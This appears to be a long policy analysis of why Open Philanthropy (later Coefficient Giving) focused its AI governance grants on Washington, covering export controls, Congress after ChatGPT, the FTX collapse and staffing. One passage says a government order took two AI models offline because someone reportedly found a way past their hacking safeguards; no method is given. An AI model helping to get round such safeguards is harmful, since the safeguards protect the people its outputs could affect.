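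It is less clear how freely the Netherlands and Japan acted. The Dutch trade minister cited national security, and the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the policy "country-neutral". Japan acted after months of American lobbying, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as US seeks to contain China*. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, recalls that some in Tokyo feared provoking Beijing and hurting Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. The United States could also threaten to extend the foreign direct product rule to its allies' machines. It widened the rule to cover more foreign equipment in December 2024, and CSIS reports that it offered exemptions to countries such as Germany and South Korea as an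 incentive to cooperate.

The allies also matched US controls only in part. Allen and Goldston found that, as of March 2025, no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none had publicly blacklisted Chinese AI and chip firms as the United States had. The allies' export laws grew out of international agreements against weapons of mass destruction. Adding an item to the main agreement on dual-use technology requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The Netherlands had to rely on a public-security clause in EU law, and Japan on a trade act of 1949.

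"The US first, then others" is thus a fair description of chipmaking equipment, where a few governments shared a worry about China and the United States could put pressure on the firms. It is a much bolder guess for the rest of Muehlhauser's list. A European laboratory does not depend on American spare parts, so it could ignore an American rule on safety tests. Other governments also did not always wait for an American lead, as Europe's early legislation on incident reports shows. Persuasion takes diplomats as well, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the US export-control agency has since lost many of the experts who negotiated such deals.

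### Power over the companies

The US government showed how much power it had over a frontier developer on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not shut out only foreigners at short notice.

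This was close to the first idea on Muehlhauser's list, but he had proposed a general threshold based on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. He had wanted to limit online access because a rival could train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. The Commerce Department instead named two products of one company, Anthropic, reportedly because someone had found a way past the safeguards on the products' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things.

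The order's legality was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Export law covers the "release" of technology, but a customer who sends a question to a model receives an answer without seeing the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

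The order still worked at once, before any court had tested it. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department lifted it on June 30 and that Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without any order. The British government's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but it did so in cooperation with the company. It is hard to imagine the British or Californian government taking an American model offline worldwide within hours by sending a letter.

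The episode went badly as a way of leading other countries. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, wrote that it angered Europeans and hurt people defending computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. But it was a poor test of Muehlhauser's guess, because he had imagined an effective policy that the United States would then ask other countries to adopt, and this was an emergency order that lasted less than three weeks.

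### Where the argument is weakest

California and the United Kingdom also had authority over leading AI companies in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's legislature can regulate them, including what they do before they release a model. Its rules are less secure than federal ones because Congress can override them with a federal law (preemption). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and is subject to British law, but its parent company is American and must obey the US government.

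Foreign regulators can also set conditions for selling to their citizens, and the European Union's market is large enough that most companies comply. But these conditions apply mainly to what a company sells, and Muehlhauser also worried about earlier risks, such as that someone might steal a dangerous model during training. A company can continue training after it leaves a foreign market, but it cannot so easily leave the country where its staff and offices are.

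China is a more serious difficulty, because American licences do not bind Chinese developers, and no government can recall the copies of a model once a company has published its weights. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States was "a couple years ahead" of China. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American ones. If the American government made its own companies pause over a dangerous ability, the pause would protect the world roughly until others caught up. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

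The case for Washington therefore held up better for chips than for models. American firms still supplied nearly all of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, and the US government could still regulate the strongest developers. There was much less evidence that American rules would eventually apply worldwide, with one partial success in chipmaking equipment.

Location also cannot explain the timing. Nvidia was already designing the leading AI chips when CSET opened in 2019, and the chip supply chain was one of CSET's early subjects. A CSET memo identified the chokepoints through which the United States and its allies could limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. Location helps explain why so much of the money was going to Washington before ChatGPT, but not why Open Philanthropy began to pay for so many more fellows and policy specialists there after 2022.

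The October 2022 controls showed that the US government would use its power over chips because of AI. Muehlhauser used their threshold as an example of which chips to track. But he said he published his list when he did because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI.

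## How much did the political opening after ChatGPT matter?

The politics of AI changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared, unlike the location of the companies and chips. Berger cited policymakers' new interest as a reason for Open Philanthropy to spend more on catastrophic risks. That interest explains the timing of the new grants better than their concentration in Washington.

### Kingdon's policy windows

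The standard theory of such openings comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who described in 1984 how subjects reach the federal agenda. His theory, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, has three "streams" that run more or less independently, rather than a sequence in which officials notice a problem, study the options and choose the best one. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one problem to another, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional aides and interest groups slowly work ideas into proposals that look feasible and affordable. In the politics stream, elections and changes in the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. Major change needs all three to come together in a policy window, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

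Political attention can shift in weeks, but a serious proposal takes years to develop, so someone has to prepare it before the attention arrives. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". This is roughly what think tanks do, which gives a funder a reason to support one through years when little happens.

Later scholars divided the window into an "agenda window", which brings a subject before policymakers, and a "decision window", in which they adopt a measure or fail to (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). Party numbers and veto powers matter much more in the decision window. Signé also summarises research by Thomas Birkland, who found that a dramatic event does not open a window by itself. It helps if the harm and its cause are clear, and if organised groups are ready to press for action.

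The theory can accommodate almost any outcome, because a law's passage can be read as proof that the streams met and its failure as proof that one was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether the theory can become more than a flexible metaphor. It is more useful here as a list of things to check than as a prediction.

### Congress from ChatGPT to the defence bill

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
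| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 16, 2023 | A Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's chief executive about rules for AI |
| May 30, 2023 | Scientists and company leaders sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| June 21, 2023 | Majority Leader Chuck Schumer launches the SAFE Innovation Framework |
| September 8, 2023 | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley propose licensing for AI |
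| September 13 to December 6, 2023 | Schumer's group holds nine AI Insight Forums |
| May 15, 2024 | The group publishes its roadmap |
| November 5, 2024 | Republicans win the presidency and the Senate |
| December 18, 2024 | Congress passes a defence bill with some AI provisions |

The May hearing was unusual because a company asked for regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified that government intervention "will be critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). Senators from both parties, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

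Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The center was an Open Philanthropy grantee, and Berger counted the statement among the results of the funder's early commitment to AI safety. Open Philanthropy was therefore doing more than reacting to an outside event, since it had helped to pay for the warning and for some of the experts who then advised on what to do. Berger thought that policymakers would have moved more slowly without this work, though he admitted that the scale of public interest had surprised him and his colleagues.

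Schumer launched his SAFE framework at CSIS, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded before 2021. The framework covered security, accountability, the "foundations" of democracy, and explainability, meaning that users should be able to learn why an AI system gave a particular answer. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* that Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch" and that ordinary hearings would be too slow. He promised forums that would do "years of work in a matter of months". The framework contained no legislative text, and Good Morning America (2023) reported that it was unclear when Congress would start putting proposals together.

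Blumenthal and Hawley went further, proposing a framework that would require AI developers to get a licence from an independent oversight body and make them legally accountable for harms. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. A year after the framework was announced, its entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI laws, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, still described it only as a proposal.

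The forums brought in more than 150 experts. According to the participant lists in the roadmap that followed, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 15 of the 31 people at the first forum worked for technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman. The senators left long-term risk, the subject that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, until the eighth forum, on the final day. Schumer planned to spend an hour that morning on the risks and an hour on solutions, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). The participants differed widely over how worried to be, but mostly agreed that more research was necessary. Afterwards Senator Mike Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

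The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and innovation. On dangerous capabilities, the senators only encouraged committees to consider rules based on what a model can do. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) pointed out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that, unlike Europe, the senators did not even contemplate a comprehensive AI law. By the end of the year members of Congress had written more than 120 bills on AI, few of which got far, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*. The defence bill contained the first AI provisions this Congress passed. They directed defence agencies to start pilot programmes and did not substantially regulate AI, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

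### Was a proposal ready?

The opening after ChatGPT put AI on the political agenda but created little opportunity to enact policy. Senators of both parties wanted to discuss AI, including its worst risks, and spent months doing so.

One explanation is that policymakers had too few detailed proposals to decide on. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article that Low (2023) reposted as *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*, described Washington's output that summer as "principles, rather than programming". Licensing was the boldest idea, and people close to Open Philanthropy supported it. Muehlhauser had put it on his list in April, and RAND's president, Matheny, told the Senate "we need a licensing regime". CSET recalled that its executive director had raised the licensing of AI software in testimony to a House committee in June. It offered its catalogue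 of AI accidents as a starting point for defining the harms that licensed companies should prevent. But a licensing law must also specify which models need a licence, what tests they must pass and who may overrule the regulator. Specialists had barely begun what Kingdon calls "softening", the process of arguing over such details until a proposal becomes acceptable.

The 2020 strategy was to fund people and institutions first. Partly as a result, many of those people were ready by 2023 but had few detailed proposals to offer.

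Still, a better draft might not have helped. The Future of AI Innovation Act was a modest bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside a federal standards agency, a basis in law. It failed despite having sponsors from both parties and support from industry. Its Republican co-sponsor, Todd Young, said that nobody had ever offered him a substantive objection to it. Axios (2024) reported that Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, was among a few Republicans who kept such measures out of bills that Congress had to pass, because he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. In committee he had tried to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator backed him. Schumer, who was not a neutral witness, blamed Senate Republicans more generally, saying that after the election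 they abandoned more than a year of work. In both accounts, the obstacle was political.

It probably also mattered that ChatGPT attracted enormous attention without doing the kind of visible damage that usually moves legislators. Signé cites a 2024 study in which Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. Neither category is the same as catastrophic risk, but the finding suggests that a surge of interest in AI doesn't necessarily put every concern about it on the agenda.

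### What the funder concluded

Open Philanthropy's stated reason appears in Berger's review of 2023, published in March 2024. He assessed AI risk by the funder's usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought it had become more important because rapid progress led him to expect larger effects from AI. More people were discussing it, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it. He also thought money could now achieve more, citing a "raft of legislation", high-level international meetings and new AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan.

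Berger was comparing catastrophic risks with global health, though, not Washington with other capitals. Two of his three institutes were outside the United States. Congress had not passed any major AI law when he wrote, whereas the European Parliament had approved the AI Act two weeks earlier. His argument supports spending more on AI policy but does not by itself explain the focus on Washington.

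Berger wrote that 2024 had brought "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023", and that the Senate's forums and framework had led to no meaningful legislation that year. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before deployment. A well-organised lobby now opposed safety rules, and France had renamed the next international summit the AI Action Summit and given safety a minor place. Berger had not predicted such a strong reaction. He wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, and noted that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some influential opponents. In 2020, Muehlhauser had already worried about such backfires.

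The Washington grants continued after the opening closed, which suggests that the opening was not the main reason for them. The traceable federal policy awards fell by more than half in 2024 but recovered most of that loss in 2025. More than half of the money awarded after 2022 came after the Insight Forums had ended. Berger's March 2025 review also announced that a director of government relations was likely to start soon.

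The timing of the earliest funding also fits imperfectly. The first fellowships and the 2022 grant to CNAS came before ChatGPT, and the first large AI grant to RAND came a month before Altman testified. RAND's October 2023 grant fits better because it came during the forums. The political opening probably encouraged Open Philanthropy to do more of what it was already doing in Washington. Kingdon's theory can also justify grants in a quiet year as preparation for the next window, but that reasoning applies to think tanks almost anywhere, not just in Washington.

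### The openings in London and Brussels

Britain and the European Union had political openings on AI in the same months as Washington, and both produced more in the short run than Congress did.

| | Congress | British government | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active period | May to December 2023 | June to November 2023 | June to December 2023 |
| Ready at the start | Broad principles, a few modest bills | A plan for a summit | A draft law from April 2021 |
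| Result | Minor defence provisions in December 2024 | An international declaration and a safety institute | The AI Act, in force from August 2024 |

Brussels best illustrates Kingdon's point about preparation. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so negotiators could add provisions on chatbots to an existing text. The final round of talks took about six months. A funder who applied Kingdon's theory literally in early 2023 would have seriously considered funding work in Brussels, which had attention, a proposal and political will.

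Europe's AI law was nearly finished, which left less for a newcomer to shape, and Open Philanthropy had few large grantees working on European policy. Early advice might have counted for more in Washington, where Schumer said experts were not even sure which questions to ask. But this argument depends on Congress eventually writing a law.

The British opening was just as brief. Rishi Sunak's government announced its AI safety summit in June 2023, held it at Bletchley Park that November, and set up its institute without waiting for legislation. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that Kingdon's theory seems to suit Britain less well than the United States or the European Union, because one party can dominate Parliament. Such a government can act once a few ministers agree. An American bill has to get through committees, two chambers and usually a president, so there are many more offices that could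 use an adviser and more points where it can be blocked. This may help explain why Washington could absorb so much philanthropic money, but it is an inference, and Berger did not give it as a reason.

Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to the British summit, so the organisation did not ignore the opening there. Because all three capitals had such an opening, it cannot explain why Open Philanthropy concentrated its funding on Washington. Judging by the results available by the end of 2024, it would have been a stronger reason to fund work in either of the other two.

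### Could grants arrive in time?

The last Insight Forum came less than seven months after Altman's testimony, and the 2024 election just under eighteen months after it. Foundations rarely work that fast, because a grantee has to apply, hire and learn the subject before it can give a senator useful advice.

Berger's reviews support this criticism. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks, so it didn't have enough staff to take all the opportunities created by AI's new prominence. It began a large hiring round in the autumn of 2023 and was still completing it the following March. The AI governance team launched its first open request for proposals in 2024, when interest in Congress was already fading. Open Philanthropy had similar delays outside AI. After a report it had commissioned on lead poisoning came out in 2021, it took another two and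 a half years to begin serious work on the problem, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the election.

The defence is that the useful grants had gone out years before. Berger described many grantees as "well-prepared" for the debate of 2023. For example, CNAS (2023) published comments from its AI Safety and Stability Project the day after Altman testified, and offered interviews with its researchers. Matheny had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money in 2019, four years before he spoke to the Senate about licensing. One fellow whom Good Ventures funded in 2022 had gone to the office of Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators behind the forums, although that does not show that the fellow influenced them.

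Being prepared got these institutions into the forums, but with only a small share of the places. CSET and CNAS each had two people there and CSIS had one, together about 3% of the 174 places on the lists. All five attended on the last day. Even a larger share might have changed little, given how the bills failed.

The early money had a better chance of influencing executive agencies, which could act on advice within months and didn't need sixty votes in the Senate. Berger listed the October 2023 executive order on AI among the events that grantees had contributed to.

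## Did the collapse of FTX push funding towards Washington?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the effects of the two events cannot be separated by looking at the dates of later grants. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. His fall gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more on those risks, as Berger explained publicly. His fall would also have been a reason to favour Washington only if further assumptions held, and there is little evidence for them.

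### What FTX's money had paid for

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch post, the fund said it planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could manage up to $1 billion. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. The fund gave more than 100 outsiders their own budgets, which ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars but were mostly towards the lower end, and it typically decided on their proposals within 72 hours. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update, FTX Future Fund (2022).

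AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Most of the AI projects that the update describes were technical research, prizes or support for students. The clearest case of funding for federal AI policy was a grant of $1 million over three years to the Federation of American Scientists, in Washington, to employ two people on AI policy and high-skill immigration. Even if all of it went to AI policy, that was 5% of the fund's AI money. The fund gave nearly as much, $820,000, to the Simon Institute in Geneva.

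Bankman-Fried spent far more on American elections, giving about $38 million to candidates and political committees in 2021 and 2022, according to Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC*, which used federal filings. Most of it went to Protect Our Future, a committee that backed candidates committed to preventing pandemics. The Intercept (2022) reported that another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, gave $12 million to a committee that supported only Republicans.

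FTX's collapse left a gap in Washington, mainly in campaign money, the largest share of which had gone to pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy's later grants to RAND, Horizon and the think tanks did not fill that gap. US law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from giving to election campaigns.

The Future Fund's staff resigned within days of the first bad news about FTX. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised them. Others had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors.

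### A smaller fortune and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy had never taken money from FTX, but Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. Much of the loss came from Moskovitz's large remaining stake in Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024 the assets had regained half of what they lost, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

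In November 2022 Open Philanthropy therefore paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, though it still made some urgent grants that looked clearly worthwhile. It lifted the pause early in 2023, once it had a new standard for judging grants. To set that standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these fields over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it over the other. They then worked out what it would cost each year to fund everything above a given rank. About 40% of their past grantmaking, by dollars, clearly met the new standard, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions.

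Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking, which might have shown whether Washington grants did better than others. The only affected grant that Berger discussed at length was one towards buying Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. Open Philanthropy agreed to the grant when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful, and later asked the owner to sell the abbey. This was a loss for Oxford, but the abbey had nothing to do with influencing a government.

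Part of the jump in federal policy awards, from $8.0 million in 2022 to $27.8 million in 2023, probably came from decisions that the pause delayed from the last weeks of 2022 into the new year. RAND's first large AI grant came in April 2023, soon after the pause ended. But a pause of a few months cannot explain RAND's second AI grant in October, or the awards of the next two years.

### Berger's calculation

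Open Philanthropy became stricter about grants on catastrophic risks and also decided to spend more on them. Both decisions follow from a shortage of money. When less money is available for the same projects, the next dollar can go to a better project, and the weakest projects that were funded before no longer deserve support.

Berger put a rough number on this. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns are logarithmic. If *S* is everything that all donors spend on a field, the good they do is

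*V*(*S*) = *k* ln *S*,

where *k* reflects how important the field is. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, *k*/*S*. A 1% fall in total spending therefore makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, and halving the total doubles it.

Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future funding for work on catastrophic risks by more than half, and so more than doubled its estimate of the value of the next dollar.

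In an invented example, donors had planned to spend $1 billion a year on these risks and now expect to spend $400 million. Another $1 million would have added *k* ln(1,001/1,000), or about 0.0010*k*, under the original plan. Now it adds *k* ln(401/400), or about 0.0025*k*, which is two and a half times as much, even though the projects are the same.

The calculation depends on Open Philanthropy's forecast of how much FTX money was coming. It was counting on tens of billions of dollars, but the Future Fund had committed about $132 million by June, so most of the money that was lost had never existed. In that sense, the next dollar had always been worth more than Open Philanthropy assumed, and FTX's collapse corrected the mistake. The logarithm is also a convenient default, and the real curve might be flatter or steeper. But Berger's conclusion holds under almost any assumption of diminishing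 returns, since a field then becomes more attractive to one large donor when the other disappears.

He also argued that Open Philanthropy's own losses were a reason to cut global health spending more than spending on catastrophic risks. Its health grants were clustered near the minimum good per dollar it would accept, while its grants on catastrophic risks varied much more. Suppose, again for illustration, that three health grants do 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 units of good per dollar and three grants on catastrophic risks do 0.5, 3 and 10. If losses lead Open Philanthropy to raise its minimum from 1.0 to 1.5, it rules out every health grant but keeps the two best grants on catastrophic risks.

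Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to global health and wellbeing, a category that included farm animal welfare. It then cut its support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, and planned to spend more on catastrophic risks.

### Does the calculation favour one capital?

This argument doesn't depend on place, and logarithmic returns alone give no reason to concentrate funding. Suppose a funder thinks that work in Washington matters three times as much as work in Brussels, and that nobody else pays for either. It does the most good by making the next dollar equally valuable in both, which means spending three dollars in Washington for every one in Brussels. With $40 million, it would spend $30 million in Washington and $10 million in Brussels. With $20 million, it would spend $15 million and $5 million. Washington's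 share is 75% either way, so a general shortage of funding shrinks both budgets without moving money between them.

The result changes if other donors are already active. Let them spend $10 million in each city, with everything else as before. The first dollar that the funder adds in Washington is now worth 3/10 of a unit, against 1/10 in Brussels, so Washington gets everything until its total reaches $30 million. Only then does Brussels get a share:

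| Funder's budget (invented) | Washington | Brussels | Washington's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $20m | $0m | 100% |
| $40m | $35m | $5m | 88% |
| $100m | $80m | $20m | 80% |

The strongest argument that the 2022 shortage pushed money towards Washington is that a funder short of money will first fund work on the government it considers most important, and add others when it can afford to. Muehlhauser's preference for starting with the United States is consistent with this, but neither he nor Berger connected that preference to a shortage of money.

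Berger has applied similar reasoning to a choice between countries at least once, and it favored work outside the United States. In September 2026, Smith (2026) asked him in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* why Coefficient Giving did not invest more in American democracy. Berger answered that the United States was very important globally but that the cause was less neglected there, and that many problems elsewhere had less support. He was not talking about AI policy, where Washington may well have been neglected in 2023. Still, his answer shows that a funder who looks for neglected work will not always prefer the United States.

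FTX's collapse could also have pushed money towards Washington more directly, by leaving good organisations there in need of rescue. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees, but it defined eligibility by subject (biosecurity, AI risk and community building), not location. The University of Maryland, in the Washington suburbs, did receive a $350,000 rescue grant, but Open Philanthropy describes the work as research on how neural networks generalise, which is technical. Open Philanthropy says another $753,162 helped individual grantees change careers.

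The main recipients of Open Philanthropy's later Washington funding do not appear to have been organisations it rescued after FTX collapsed. RAND, Horizon and CNAS received about three-quarters of the traceable federal policy awards from 2023 to 2025, and none of them was on the FTX Future Fund's public list of grants in July 2022. That list was incomplete, so they may have received or expected money from FTX. But CNAS was already an Open Philanthropy grantee, and Horizon had grown out of an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

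### What happened when money became plentiful

If a shortage of money had kept the funding in Washington, more of it should have gone elsewhere once the shortage ended, which it did quickly. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, despite its losses. Coefficient Giving raised its giving by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and by September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith.

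The share of AI policy money going abroad may have risen a little. If the $6.7 million in traceable awards for work on other governments and international bodies all dates from 2024 and 2025, Washington's share by target government fell from 100% in 2023 to 84% in those two years (34.5 ÷ [34.5 + 6.7]). That resembles the pattern in the table, except that the AI policy budget fell instead of rising. Traceable awards averaged about $21 million a year in 2024 and 2025, down from $27.8 million in 2023. Most of the extra AI money went to technical safety research, because staff decided in early 2025 that better models had made experiments more useful and that the field's main shortages were now funding and people.

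The earlier totals leave out two smaller awards that suggest the same priorities. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 for the Tony Blair Institute, based in London, to publish papers on AI governance and brief policymakers. The Center for Responsible Innovation, an American nonprofit that works on AI policy, got $3 million. Adding both to the totals for 2023 to 2025 leaves Washington's share at about 90%.

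The signs from 2026 are mixed. When Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January, it said that giving in this field would probably keep growing that year. A public listing of the request welcomed applicants from anywhere in the world, and Granted AI includes international governance among its subjects, but neither shows who gets the money. Coefficient Giving also decided to put less staff time into the call and more into looking for gaps itself, so where the grants go will depend more on where its staff look.

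A clearer sign of wider interests came in June 2026, when Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poor and middle-income countries. The money can pay for policy development as well as research, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Even the lower figure exceeds all the traceable awards for AI policy abroad from 2023 to 2025. But a programme to spread the benefits of AI in Africa or South Asia serves a different purpose from EU regulation of frontier developers, so it doesn't show that catastrophic-risk funding had moved.

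A much bigger test will come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In July, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimated that Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation had perhaps $400 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% a year would come to $40 billion, though he stressed that both figures were very uncertain. In the same discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

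Berger expected well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of existing organisations such as his, but he also expected historically large increases in giving for AI safety. If even a small part of that reaches Coefficient Giving's policy work, a shortage of money will no longer be a plausible reason to put off work in other capitals. Caleb Watney's appointment to lead AI policy work in Washington doesn't show whether scarcity explains the focus on that city, since a richer funder would expand there too. If scarcity is the explanation, work should also grow in places such as Brussels and London, but there was no clear sign of this by December 2026.

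## Did a small staff, existing contacts or company ties shape the choice?

Open Philanthropy's money recovered within a few years of 2022, but its AI governance team was still short of people in 2026. Staff often said in public that the shortage made them pass up good grants. Three explanations for the focus on Washington are inferences: that the shortage pushed the team towards it, that the funder stayed with people it already knew, and that its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic influenced what it paid for.

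### A team that hired late

In October 2023 staff answered questions from possible job applicants in an online forum thread, Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023). Someone asked why the AI teams were recruiting only now, after being short of people for so long. Muehlhauser replied that he had led the AI governance work since about 2019, but for a few years had been very unclear about strategy. Priorities shifted quickly, and he thought it risky to hire people into jobs that might disappear. "In retrospect, this was a mistake," he wrote, and he wished he had started to expand the team by 2021. By 2022 he had almost no time for any of the work in front of him. Two or so unadvertised hiring rounds then brought in Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell. He wrote that all of them were already overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities.

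Muehlhauser was trying to attract applicants, so he had a reason to stress how much the team needed them. But he was also admitting a serious mistake, which makes his account easier to believe. The mistake followed from the 2020 strategy. Doubt about which policies would help was a good reason to fund research before campaigns, but he had also treated it as a reason not to hire. When he became more confident about policy in 2023, he had very few staff to act on his views.

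Some of the shortage was self-imposed. Two colleagues said in the same session that without the top few candidates in earlier hiring rounds, they would probably have hired nobody, or far fewer people. One guessed that the hiring bar had been somewhat too high.

That autumn Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on its AI governance team for generalists, a specialist in technical governance and someone to lead its work on US policy advocacy. The team aimed to give away more than $100 million a year, which would be about $25 million for each of the four people Muehlhauser had mentioned, including himself.

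The generalists could live almost anywhere and could specialise. The advertisement listed nine possible fields, including EU policy, UK policy, China, international governance and developing US policy. Advocating US policy, however, was a separate job "due to its high priority". That job was in Washington, and the person hired would probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year to work that might involve lobbyists and media campaigns.

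This is close to a public statement that Washington was the priority. The advertisement included a post dedicated to American policy and also listed American policy among the options, where Brussels and London appeared only as options. But it doesn't explain why Washington came first, and it concerns staff rather than the whole budget. Even $30 million would have been less than a third of what the team hoped to give each year.

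### How a shortage of staff can favour one capital

Muehlhauser had written that April that he knew much less about policymaking outside the United States. Without that knowledge, a busy team has to spend time learning who matters in Brussels, which proposals are realistic and whose advice to trust before it can judge a grant there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team can investigate 15 grants a year. Its best grant in Washington would do 30 units of good, the next 29, and so on. The list for Brussels is identical, but the team already knows Washington, and learning about Brussels would take as much time as ten investigations.

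| Team's capacity | Washington only | Learn Brussels first, then fund both |
|---|---|---|
| 15 investigations | 30 + 29 + … + 16 = 345 units | 5 grants: 30 + 30 + 29 + 29 + 28 = 146 units |
| 30 investigations | 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 units | 20 grants: 2 × (30 + 29 + … + 21) = 510 units |

The small team does better by staying in Washington. The larger one should divide its grants equally, although neither city has changed.

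The team has to learn about Brussels only once, which weakens the argument. From the second year, even the small team could make eight grants in Washington and seven in Brussels, for 401 units a year instead of 345. It would then take about four years to make up the 199 units lost in the first year. A patient funder would accept that, but one that expected transformative AI soon might not. Hiring somebody who already knows Brussels would shorten the wait.

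If staff time was what kept the team in Washington, then, its work should have spread to other capitals as it hired.

### Where the new staff went

The team grew quickly, but for more than two years it mostly advertised for Americanists.

| | Team | Annual giving | Specialist policy staff wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | At least 4 | Target above $100m | US advocacy lead; technical governance specialist |
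| Early 2025 | 9 | Target above $150m | US policy adviser |
| October 2025 | 11 | Target of "hundreds of millions" | One or two US policy advisers |
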